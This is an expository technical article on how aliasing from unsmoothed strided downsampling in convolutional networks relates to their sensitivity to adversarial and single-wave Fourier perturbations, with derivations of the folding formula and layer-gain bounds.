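# Aliasing in Strided Downsampling and the Vulnerability of Convolutional Networks to Fourier Perturbations

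## Convolutional networks, image frequencies and adversarial perturbations

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a long stack of small learned filters, ending with a score for each possible label. Along the way it shrinks the image several times, usually by keeping every second row and column of numbers and discarding the rest. Signal engineers smooth a signal before downsampling it, because otherwise fine detail appears as false coarse detail, an error called aliasing. Most convolutional networks skip the smoothing. Since about 2018 researchers have studied the effects of this omission, and several suspect that it contributes to a better-known weakness of these networks: their predictions change when someone adds a faint, well-chosen pattern to the image. Some of these patterns are just a single wave of light and dark stripes across the whole image.

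### Convolution, stride and pooling

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a kernel, a small block of weights that is often three by three, across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products to get one entry in an output grid, the feature map. If the input has several channels, the kernel has separate weights for each, and the layer adds the results together. A layer usually has many kernels and so produces many feature maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinearity, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

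The stride is the distance between one position of the kernel and the next. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe a stride of 2 in two equivalent ways. Either the kernel moves two pixels at a time, or it moves one pixel at a time and the layer discards every second result. The second description is more useful here because it splits a strided convolution into an ordinary filter followed by a step that only discards samples. On an image, the layer discards samples along both axes, so one value in four remains.

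Pooling layers also shrink feature maps, but they use a fixed rule instead of learned weights. Average pooling replaces each small window, such as two pixels by two, with its mean, and max pooling replaces it with its largest value. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) separates both, like the strided convolution, into an operation computed at every position and a step that discards some of the results. The first operation is a blur in average pooling, but in max pooling it is a sliding maximum, which does not blur.

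The residual network, or ResNet, has all of these parts, and many experiments on aliasing use some version of it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presented the original design, built for images 224 pixels wide. A 7×7 convolution with stride 2 first reduces the width to 112, and a 3×3 max pool with stride 2 reduces it to 56. Three later groups of layers each begin with a stride-2 step, reducing the width to 28, 14 and then 7.

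There is a less obvious place where a ResNet downsamples. Its characteristic feature is the skip connection, which carries the input of a block around the block and adds it to the output. Addition needs two maps of equal size, so wherever a block halves its map the skip connection must do so too. He and colleagues give it a stride of 2, and in one of their two versions a 1×1 kernel. Such a kernel can mix channels, but it covers a single pixel and so cannot average neighbours. The connection therefore drops three positions out of every four with no smoothing at all. (Their other version passes the values through unchanged, again at stride 2, and has the same property.)

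### Waves in an image and the Nyquist limit

Any image is a sum of waves, and the discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each wave it contains. For one channel $x$ of an image $N$ pixels wide and high, the transform is

$$X[k,l]=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[m,n]\,e^{-2\pi i(km+ln)/N}.$$

The number $X[k,l]$ describes the wave that completes $k$ cycles down the image and $l$ cycles across it. Its magnitude gives the wave's strength, and its angle gives the position of the crests.

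In a 32×32 pixel image, the wave at frequency (0, 0) is a uniform grey. The wave at (0, 1) has one broad light band and one broad dark band, side by side. At (0, 16), light and dark columns alternate, and at (16, 16), single pixels alternate in both directions like a chessboard. The index runs to 31, but indices above 16 duplicate lower-frequency waves. For example, a wave of 31 cycles has the same pixel values as a wave of one cycle running the other way. The highest frequency this grid can hold without ambiguity is therefore 16 cycles in 32 pixels, or half a cycle per pixel, which is called its Nyquist limit.

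If the kernel wraps around at the edges of the image, a convolution with stride 1 multiplies each $X[k,l]$ by a number that depends only on the kernel, and no wave turns into another. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, so for them this is an approximation. A two-pixel horizontal average, for example, multiplies the uniform grey by 1 and the alternating columns by 0.

Discarding samples, by contrast, can cause aliasing, in which a wave too fine for the new grid appears as a coarser one. If a layer keeps every second column of the 32, the new grid has 16 columns and a Nyquist limit of 8 cycles. The pattern of alternating light and dark columns has 16 cycles, which is above that limit. Only its light columns remain, and no later layer can distinguish the resulting uniform grey from a real one. To prevent aliasing, a prefilter must remove every wave above the new limit before the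 samples are discarded. Average pooling contains a weak prefilter. Its two-pixel average removes the alternating columns, but it still passes about 70% of the amplitude of a wave at the new limit, and nearly as much of waves just above it.

Early networks used average pooling. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) reports that max pooling replaced average pooling because it performed better, that strided convolutions then became popular too, and that neither explicitly guards against aliasing. A strided convolution could still learn to do so, since training can turn its kernel into a blur. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025) write in *Aliasing in Convnets* that stride "inherently introduces aliasing", which is right in the sense that a kernel a few pixels wide cannot remove all frequencies above the Nyquist limit. The amount of aliasing in a trained network depends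 on its weights and has to be measured.

### How the subject began: images shifted by one pixel

Aliasing first drew attention in this field through research on small image shifts, which had little to do with attacks. Convolution seems to guarantee that moving an object in an image only moves the network's response to it, leaving the predicted label unchanged. Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, using several well-known networks and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard large image collection, which has 1,000 classes. In some of their tests, moving or resizing the image by one pixel changed the predicted class nearly 30% of the time.

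That figure comes from photographs that Azulay and Weiss had shrunk and placed on a larger background, unlike anything in the training data. When they cropped photographs as in ordinary training, the rate fell from 29% to 14% for one ResNet with 50 layers, and from 20% to 6% for another from a different software library. So the networks fail partly because they don't generalize to unfamiliar pictures. But the sampling theorem explains why the architecture gives no protection in such cases. In the striped example above, a shift of one column makes the surviving columns all dark instead of all light. Zhang gives a similar example for max pooling. The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, pooled in pairs, becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row is first shifted by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

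Zhang added a blur before the step that discards samples, which made networks more stable under shifts. In a later revision of their paper, Azulay and Weiss found that this only partly solved the problem. On shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the predictions of networks with the blur about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinearities. In a purely linear network, blurring the input once would be enough, but a ReLU puts sharp corners into a smooth signal, and these contain high frequencies. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) argue more generally in *Alias-Free Convnets* that a ReLU can create arbitrarily high frequencies, so some aliasing occurs even without downsampling.

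### Adversarial perturbations

Azulay and Weiss stress that they applied the same one-pixel shift to every image and did not search for a harmful one. An adversarial perturbation is found by such a search. If a network classifies an image $x$ correctly, an adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$, within a set size limit, such that the network gives $x+\delta$ a different label.

The agreed size is called the budget, usually written ε, and is commonly measured in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual budgets on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images in ten classes, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2; on ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to eight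 of 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by little more than two steps, though an attacker may also concentrate the whole change in one pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a single linear unit to explain why such small changes can matter. If the unit has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, and every input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. The harm therefore depends much more on the perturbation's direction than on its size, so it makes sense to ask which directions are harmful.

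Three attacks recur in the experiments on aliasing.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes how the network's loss $L$ (its error on the correct label $y$) responds to each pixel value. It then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings the image back within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from many random points, got nearly the same final loss each time, and concluded that other attacks based on gradients would seldom do much better.
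- AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled, runs two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, another attack with full access to the network, and one that only queries the network's outputs. It leaves the tester no settings to tune, and a network gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it.

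Measured robustness depends on the attack used, so resistance to FGSM alone is very weak evidence that a defence works. Even PGD can fail if a network's outputs are so extreme that its gradient rounds to zero, because PGD then has no gradient to follow and the network looks robust. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it lowered the accuracy under attack by more than 10% for 13 of them.

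The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the network while it learns, and train it on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ ranges over the budget. An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under PGD. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveys 186 adversarially trained models, and the strongest on CIFAR-10 keeps 75.28% under AutoAttack, with 93.6% on clean images. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, so robustness still has a price in accuracy.

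Adversarial training also takes longer. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, report that it increases training time by a factor of seven to fifteen. Training against FGSM takes far less computation but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM. These drawbacks are one reason to look for architectural changes that improve native robustness, which is the accuracy under attack of a network trained only on clean images.

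### Three claims about aliasing and robustness

The argument that aliasing makes convolutional networks vulnerable often combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that networks shrink their feature maps without smoothing, so a fine pattern added to the image turns into false coarse structure inside the network. The second is that this false structure changes the label. The third is that the patterns that do this best are waves.

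The claim that trained networks alias is about their feature maps, and one can check it by comparing the frequencies in a map before and after downsampling. By itself it implies nothing about predictions, because later layers might give no weight to the false structure that aliasing creates. The networks in question classify clean images very well.

The claim that aliasing makes networks less robust is causal. If networks with more aliasing were easier to attack, that would be consistent with the claim, but it would be equally consistent with adversarial training reducing both aliasing and vulnerability independently. A better test is to change only the downsampling. Grabinski and colleagues did this with a pooling layer that prevents aliasing, and robustness improved only marginally in networks trained on clean images. They had expected this result because they think removing aliasing helps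 only in combination with adversarial training. They therefore reject the simplest version of the causal claim, although they hold that networks alias and that this matters.

Aliasing makes networks sensitive to particular Fourier directions, which are perturbations made of a single wave across the whole image. The sensitivity itself is well documented. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) added one fixed wave to every image and recorded the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changed. The fool ratio was around 40% for various architectures when the perturbation had an ℓ∞ size of 10/255, and around 70% at 20/255. They needed only the network's predicted labels to find an effective wave.

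Whether aliasing is the cause is much less clear, because Tsuzuku and Sato derive the effect for a stack of linear convolutions with stride 1, which discards no samples. Such a stack multiplies each wave by some factor, so the input direction it amplifies most is the wave with the largest factor. (In a colour image, that wave can have a different strength in each channel.) Gradient descent may add to the effect, since it tends to favour some frequencies over others even in networks that never downsample. A high fool ratio for a single wave is therefore poor evidence of aliasing. In Tsuzuku and Sato's analysis, striding can make the most sensitive direction a mixture of a few waves, exactly those that become indistinguishable on the smaller grid.

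## How striding folds one frequency onto another

When a layer discards samples, the grid size and stride alone determine which waves become indistinguishable. The rule is easiest to derive for a single row of numbers, and it applies to images along each axis in turn.

### The folding formula

A downsampling layer convolves a row of $D$ numbers $x[0],\dots,x[D-1]$ with a prefilter $m$ to get $v$, then keeps every $S$-th entry, $z[n]=v[Sn]$. The stride $S$ is assumed to divide $D$, so the output has $M=D/S$ entries. In average pooling, $m$ is a fixed average. In a strided convolution, it is the learned kernel, and in a ResNet's 1×1 skip connection, it is a single number.

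The Fourier transform in this derivation carries a factor that keeps the length of the signal unchanged:

$$\hat x[k]=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{n=0}^{D-1}x[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/D}.$$

If the row wraps around at its ends, the convolution multiplies each coefficient by the filter's response at that frequency, $\hat m[k]=\sum_n m[n]e^{-2\pi i kn/D}$, so $\hat v[k]=\hat m[k]\,\hat x[k]$. Now write the samples that the layer keeps as a sum of waves. Since $S/D=1/M$,

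$$v[Sn]=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{j=0}^{D-1}\hat v[j]\,e^{2\pi i jSn/D}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{j=0}^{D-1}\hat v[j]\,e^{2\pi i jn/M}.$$

Adding $M$ to $j$ multiplies the last exponential by $e^{2\pi i n}$, which is 1. On the smaller grid, the waves $j$, $j+M$, $j+2M$ and so on therefore have the same value at every position. Grouping them, and comparing the result with the transform of a row of length $M$, gives

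$$\hat z[t]=\frac{1}{\sqrt S}\sum_{k=0}^{S-1}\hat m[kM+t]\,\hat x[kM+t],\qquad t=0,\dots,M-1.$$

*Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) uses this form to analyse pooling. It amounts to cutting the filtered spectrum into $S$ pieces of length $M$ and adding them entry by entry. The $S$ frequencies in each sum form an alias group. *Walrus* (2025), which describes a network that simulates fluids and other continuous media, writes the same sum as one wave plus $S-1$ aliases. The wave that belongs at output frequency $t$ is the first term in the sum when $t$ is below $M/2$ and the last when $t$ is above it, because indices above $M/2$ stand for negative frequencies.

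The prefilter acts on each wave before striding adds the waves in a group together. Afterward only their sum remains, in which two waves may reinforce or cancel each other. The result can be visible. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri et al., 2025) studies networks that produce maps of the evidence for a diagnosis. Strided convolutions left grid patterns in those maps, and switching to anti-aliased downsampling removed them.

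For images, the formula applies first to the rows and then to the columns, so an alias group has $S^2$ members. With stride 2 on an image $N$ pixels wide and high, and $M=N/2$, the four members are

$$(k,l),\quad (k+M,\,l),\quad (k,\,l+M),\quad (k+M,\,l+M).$$

Halving a 32×32 image, for example, folds uniform grey, alternating rows, alternating columns and the chessboard onto the same frequency. Aliasing can also flip the slant of a wave, as when a fine diagonal wave at (3, 13) becomes a coarse one at (3, −3) on the 16×16 grid. As *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* notes, every halving divides the number of distinguishable frequencies by four. If an ImageNet ResNet had no nonlinearities, its five halvings would combine 1,024 input frequencies into each frequency of its last feature map.

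### An example with eight samples

Let $D=8$ and $S=2$, so $M=4$, and start without a prefilter. The slow wave $\cos(2\pi n/8)$ has the values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71. The faster wave $\cos(2\pi\cdot 3n/8)$ has the values 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71. They differ only at the odd positions, which downsampling discards, so both become 1, 0, −1, 0.

The formula gives the same answer. A real cosine with 3 cycles has two nonzero coefficients, at 3 and at 5 (which stands for −3). The slow wave's coefficients are at 1 and 7. Input frequencies 1 and 5 fold onto output frequency 1, and 3 and 7 fold onto output frequency 3, so each wave contributes equally to the same two outputs. Subtracting the fast wave from a slow wave of equal amplitude therefore makes the layer's output zero.

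The alternating pattern $\varepsilon(-1)^n$ has one nonzero coefficient, at frequency 4. Striding combines input frequencies 0 and 4 into output frequency 0, so the pattern becomes the constant $\varepsilon$, as if the whole signal had become slightly brighter. If the layer kept the odd positions instead, the constant would be $-\varepsilon$.

A prefilter changes how much of each wave reaches the sum. The two-sample average $[1,1]/2$ multiplies a wave of $k$ cycles by $\cos(\pi k/8)$. The filter $[1,2,1]/4$, which is that average applied twice, multiplies it by $\cos^2(\pi k/8)$.

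| Cycles in 8 samples | Cycles in 4 samples after striding | Amplitude, no prefilter | Amplitude, [1,1]/2 | Amplitude, [1,2,1]/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.924 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.383 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both filters remove the alternating pattern completely but only weaken the three-cycle wave. Its strength relative to the true one-cycle wave falls from 100% to 41% with the first filter and 17% with the second. The second filter also weakens the true wave more, by 15% instead of 8%. Short filters always involve some trade-off like this because their response falls gradually, not all at once at the new Nyquist limit.

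### A strided gradient filter under attack

*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) uses a very small system to show how an attacker could exploit this folding. The system computes the horizontal gradient of an image, the change in brightness from left to right, and discards samples through its stride. Adding a high-frequency pattern with an ℓ∞ size of 16/255 left the image looking the same to a person but completely changed the gradient map. In the paper's Fourier plots, the pattern starts at the edges, far from the low and middle frequencies that make up most of a photograph, and lies on top of them after the stride.

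In a single row of pixels, the gradient filter $g[n]=x[n+1]-x[n]$ turns the perturbation $\varepsilon(-1)^n$ into $-2\varepsilon(-1)^n$. A stride of 2 keeps only the even positions, where this value is always $-2\varepsilon$, so the output contains a constant false slope. At $\varepsilon=16/255$, the slope has a magnitude of 32 brightness steps per pixel, which would be much larger than the true gradient in any smooth part of a photograph. By slowly varying the strength of the alternation along the row, an attacker can create any coarse pattern in the output up to that magnitude.

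The attacker also knows in advance which positions will be kept, because ordinary subsampling keeps the same indices for every input, as *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba add that an attacker can use the discarded samples to make the pattern stronger or harder to see.

The filter doubles the perturbation because it amplifies fast waves more than slow ones. With stride 1 the gradient would also be wrong by $2\varepsilon$, but the sign of the error would alternate from one position to the next, and later layers could cancel it by averaging neighbours. The stride makes the error steady, so averaging no longer cancels it. If the system had used a two-sample average in place of the gradient, the same perturbation would have had no effect. The example therefore proves that a strided layer can be very easy to attack,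 but how easy depends on its filter, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba chose by hand.

A trained layer also has many filters, and their combined outputs can distinguish waves that no single filter's output can. Suppose one channel computes the sum of each pair of neighbours and a second computes the difference, both with stride 2. Each channel aliases, but half the sum plus or minus half the difference gives back both original numbers, so the layer loses no information. The general theory of Haider and colleagues covers this case by measuring a layer's aliasing with terms that add up contributions from all its channels. For the sum and difference pair, those contributions cancel exactly.

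Networks can learn to exploit this. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* trained networks to classify 32×32 wave patterns by frequency, with 400 possible frequencies. The ResNets downsampled twice and still beat fully connected networks, which never downsample. A 20-layer ResNet reached 99.2% accuracy, although more than half of the frequency components in its intermediate maps were aliased. When the patterns were noisier, extra channels helped but extra depth did not, which fits the explanation that channels compensate for one another.

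An image classifier may not recover the original wave, even though these networks can. Their task required them to tell frequencies apart, whereas training a network to recognise dogs does not reward this. The toy system also has no labels, so it cannot be used to show that a false gradient changes a prediction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested that separately by training classifiers with less aliasing and attacking them.

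### New frequencies from ReLU

Unlike a convolution with stride 1, a nonlinearity can create new waves. For example, squaring a cosine produces a wave at twice the original frequency, since $\cos^2\theta=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos 2\theta$. The new frequency may be too high for the grid to represent, in which case the wave aliases even without downsampling. In the eight-sample example, squaring the three-cycle wave produces a six-cycle wave, which has the same samples as a two-cycle wave. Squaring the one-cycle wave also produces a two-cycle wave. Both squared signals are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, repeated, so no later layer can recover which wave produced them.

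More generally, applying a polynomial of degree $d$ to a signal raises its highest frequency by a factor of at most $d$, as *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) shows in a short proof. Multiplying waves adds their frequencies, so if a signal's highest frequency is $B$, the highest frequency in its $d$th power is $dB$. Only the top wave multiplied by itself $d$ times reaches $dB$, and the lower powers in the polynomial produce only frequencies below it.

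ReLU is not a polynomial, and no such limit applies to it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, who work on networks that generate sound, write out the result for a single sine wave:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\sin\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac{\sin\theta}{2}-\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{\cos2\theta}{3}+\frac{\cos4\theta}{15}+\frac{\cos6\theta}{35}+\cdots\right).$$

When a ReLU is applied to a sine wave of amplitude 1, the original frequency keeps half its amplitude. The output also contains a wave at twice that frequency with amplitude 0.21, and waves at four and six times the frequency with amplitudes 0.04 and 0.02. Most of the new content is therefore at low multiples of the original frequency, but if the original wave is near the Nyquist limit, even the wave at twice its frequency folds back. Smoother functions produce less new content. In *Aliasing Reduction in Neural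 Amp Modeling by Smoothing Activations*, Sato and Smith (2025) compared nonlinearities in networks that imitate guitar amplifiers and found that smoother ones tended to alias less, without a substantial loss of accuracy.

Because polynomials have a limit and ReLU does not, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba approximate ReLU with a polynomial of degree 4:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t)\approx\frac t2-\frac{t^4-18t^2-9}{24\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

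If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the polynomial approximation has a mean squared error below 1%. The mean squared aliasing error of the true function is provably at most twice that of the approximation, provided the grid is fine enough for the polynomial. For degree 4, the incoming map should therefore use no more than a quarter of the frequency range its grid allows. A network can meet this condition by blurring the map, interpolating it onto a finer grid before the ReLU, or combining the two.

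The normal distribution is a strong assumption. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba justify it by noting that batch normalization, which gives each channel zero mean and unit variance, usually comes just before the ReLU. But batch normalization does not make the values normally distributed, and the approximation fails for extreme values. At $t=5$ the polynomial gives about −0.3 instead of 5. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also warn that blurring is not enough against an attacker. If a perturbed input consists mostly of high frequencies, a small aliasing error may still be large compared with the low-frequency signal the network is supposed to use.

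Michaeli and colleagues avoid the approximation by using a polynomial as the nonlinearity. For degree $d$, they interpolate the map onto a grid $(d+1)/2$ times finer, apply the polynomial, filter out everything above the original grid's frequency limit, and return to that grid. Some waves fold on the finer grid, but only to frequencies that the filter removes. No finite grid is fine enough for ReLU. Michaeli and colleagues also identify a source of aliasing that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba do not list. Some recent networks rescale every pixel by its own factor, and multiplying one map by another creates new frequencies, as squaring does.

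There is direct evidence that nonlinearities have this effect in trained networks, though it comes from image generators, not classifiers. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* examined a decoder whose output images have unusually strong content at the highest frequencies. On real photographs, power rose by 0.14 (on a base-10 logarithmic scale) from the low point of the spectrum's upper end to its last frequency. Removing the nonlinearities while keeping the trained weights eliminated the rise. With random weights instead of trained ones, the rise was 0.06, so training also affects how much of the new content survives.

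### Max pooling

Max pooling creates new frequencies and then folds them. Both steps are visible in Zhang's row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, whose pooled values changed so much after a shift of one place. The row consists of a constant, 0.5, and a wave of two cycles, with none of the alternating pattern. The sliding maximum turns it into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which has a mean of 0.75 and contains the alternating pattern with amplitude 0.25. Stride 2 folds that pattern onto the constant, which lowers the mean to 0.5 at the even positions and raises it to 1 at the odd positions, the ones the layer keeps if the row is shifted.

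A blur between the maximum and the stride corrects this. With $[1,2,1]/4$, Zhang gets 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 in one case and 0.75 throughout in the other, so the means now match. Blurring the row before the maximum is less effective, because the maximum then creates a new alternating pattern. Blurring first gives means of 0.5 and 0.75, so the gap is half what it was.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba blur in both places. They have no theorem for the first blur, because no low-degree polynomial approximates the maximum well. Instead, they treat max pooling as irregular sampling that picks one value from each window, and they set the strength of the blur by the average spacing of the picked values. They describe this argument as heuristic.

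## Which input directions a strided layer amplifies most

The folding formula gives the output frequency of each wave in a perturbation, and the wave's output amplitude depends on the filter. A layer without nonlinearities is a matrix $T$ acting on the pixel values, so we can calculate exactly which input it amplifies most. Its gain on a perturbation $\delta$ is $\|T\delta\|_2/\|\delta\|_2$, the length of the change in the output divided by the length of the change in the input. The largest possible gain is the largest singular value of $T$, and the input that reaches it is the corresponding right singular vector.

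Tsuzuku and Sato prove two propositions about this input, one for stacks of layers with stride 1 and one for a single layer with a larger stride.

### Stride 1 favours a single wave

When a single-channel image wraps around at its edges, a convolution with stride 1 only multiplies each wave $k$ by the filter's response $\hat m[k]$. Different waves are perpendicular both before and after the layer, so they cannot reinforce each other. The squared gain on a mixture is a weighted average of the squared gains on its waves, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The most amplified input is therefore the wave with the largest $|\hat m[k]|$. This is uniform grey for the filter $[1,1]/2$, with a gain of 1, and the alternating pattern for the difference of two neighbours, with a gain of 2.

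Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, worked out the case of several channels. At each frequency, the layer multiplies the wave's amplitudes in the input channels by a small matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Together, the singular values of these matrices are the singular values of the whole layer. For a 32×32 map with 64 channels in and out, this replaces one 65,536×65,536 matrix with 1,024 matrices of size 64×64.

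Tsuzuku and Sato's Proposition 2 extends the result to a stack of layers. No layer in the stack moves anything between frequencies, so at each frequency the stack also acts as a small matrix, the product of its layers' matrices. The stack's most amplified input is a wave at the frequency whose product has the largest singular value. The corresponding right singular vector $a$ sets the wave's strength and phase in each colour channel. The result still holds with a skip connection around the stack, which only adds the identity to each product, or with batch normalization at test time, which only rescales channels.

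By the proposition, at least one of the most amplified inputs is a single wave. If several waves tie for the largest gain, mixtures of them are amplified equally. A complex wave and its mirror image always tie, and together they make up a real cosine, so restricting inputs to real images does not reduce the largest gain. The proposition holds for any weights, trained or random, and does not show how much more the best wave is amplified than the others. For example, it holds for a layer that copies its input, which has a gain of 1 in every direction.

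### A stride mixes the waves of an alias group

Proposition 5 covers a single layer with stride $S$. The proof treats the layer as a stride-1 convolution followed by a step that discards samples. The convolution rescales each wave, and discarding samples then folds each alias group onto one frequency. Waves from the same group can then reinforce each other, while waves from different groups remain perpendicular, so the layer's matrix splits into one block per alias group. Each block has a row for every output channel and a column for each of the group's $S^2$ waves in each input channel. The right singular vectors of a block are mixtures of that group's waves, and one of the blocks has the layer's largest singular value.

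A ResNet's 1×1 skip connection with stride 2 is an extreme case. With one channel and a weight of 1, it keeps one pixel in each 2×2 block and discards the other three. A wave therefore loses three quarters of its energy and has a gain of 1/2, except in the special case where it folds onto its own mirror image. Uniform grey, alternating rows, alternating columns and the chessboard, added in equal amounts, cancel everywhere except at one pixel in each block. If the layer keeps that pixel, the gain of the sum is 1, twice that of any of the four waves alone.

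In the linear theory, sensitivity to single waves does not depend on striding. Striding spreads the most sensitive direction over several frequencies, which makes a single wave a less efficient perturbation.

### Discarding samples cannot raise a layer's largest gain

For any input, a strided layer outputs a subset of the values that the same layer would output with stride 1. Removing entries from a vector cannot increase its ℓ2 norm, so striding cannot increase the layer's ℓ2 gain on any input, and therefore cannot increase its maximum gain.

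The folding formula shows how much the stride lowers it. For one channel on a row of numbers, the output at frequency $t$ is $1/\sqrt S$ times a sum of products $\hat m[kM+t]\,\hat x[kM+t]$, where $M$ is the length of the output. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest for an input of fixed length when each wave's amplitude is proportional to the complex conjugate of the filter's response to it. The gain of the alias group is then

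$$g_t=\sqrt{\frac1S\sum_{k=0}^{S-1}\big|\hat m[kM+t]\big|^2}\ \le\ \max_k\big|\hat m[kM+t]\big|.$$

The gain is the root mean square of the filter's responses to the $S$ waves in the group. It equals the largest response only if the filter passes all the waves equally, and such a filter provides no anti-aliasing. If the filter passes one wave and blocks the others, the gain is $1/\sqrt S$ times the response to that wave. *LEAN* (2020), a method for removing unneeded filters from a network, computes the same quantity for images by splitting a stride-2 convolution into four ordinary convolutions on subsampled images and taking the length of a column of four numbers at each frequency.

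In the eight-sample example, the filter $[1,1]/2$ has a response of 0.924 to the one-cycle wave (π/4 radians per sample) and 0.383 to the three-cycle wave (3π/4). Stride 2 maps both waves to the same output frequency, and the group's gain is $\sqrt{(0.924^2+0.383^2)/2}=0.707$.

| Input | Gain with stride 1 | Gain with stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-cycle wave | 0.924 | 0.653 |
| Three-cycle wave | 0.383 | 0.271 |
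| Best mixture for stride 2 | 0.866 | 0.707 |

The mixtures that the layer amplifies most have 85% of their energy in the one-cycle wave and 15% in the three-cycle wave. One such mixture is the staircase 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0, whose pairs average to 1, 0, −1, 0. The layer amplifies it more than either pure wave because the two values in each pair are equal, so averaging them cancels nothing.

Every other alias group of this filter also has a gain of 0.707, so the layer amplifies no group more than another. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) proves that its upper and lower bounds on the gain of a strided layer coincide when the kernel is no larger than the stride. The kernel's windows then do not overlap, so for one channel the largest gain is the kernel's Euclidean norm, which is $\sqrt{1/4+1/4}$ here and 1/2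 for 2×2 average pooling.

The calculation also gives a modest argument for prefilters. At stride 2 without a prefilter, uniform grey has a gain of 0.707, while the worst mixture in its group has a gain of 1. The averaging prefilter leaves the gain on grey unchanged and lowers the worst-case gain to 0.707.

The analysis above applies to perturbations with an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can change any one output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the kernel's weights. Striding does not change this maximum, because it only discards neighbouring outputs.

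### Two layers in a row

Even if a stride never raises a layer's gain, aliasing can make a linear network more sensitive, because folding changes what later layers do to a perturbation. Suppose a layer that computes the difference of two neighbours is followed by one that averages two neighbours. With stride 1, their largest gains are 2 and 1, but their largest combined gain is only 1, because the average removes the alternating pattern, which the difference amplifies most.

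If the difference layer has a stride of 2, its own largest gain falls from 2 to 1.41. But the layer now turns the alternating pattern into a constant, which the average passes in full, so the largest combined gain of the two layers rises from 1 to 1.41.

The rise occurs because the stride changes which positions the second layer averages. Neighbours on the small grid were two apart in the original row, where the alternating pattern has equal values. A stride-1 network that averaged those same positions would have a combined gain of 2, higher than that of the strided pair. One can rewrite any linear strided stack as a stride-1 network by spreading the later kernels out over the original grid and discarding the unneeded positions in a single step at the end. Proposition 5 therefore extends to whole stacks, with the strides multiplied together. For an ImageNet ResNet without nonlinearities,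 the most amplified input could mix as many as 1,024 waves, a much weaker constraint than the limit of four for a single stride-2 layer.

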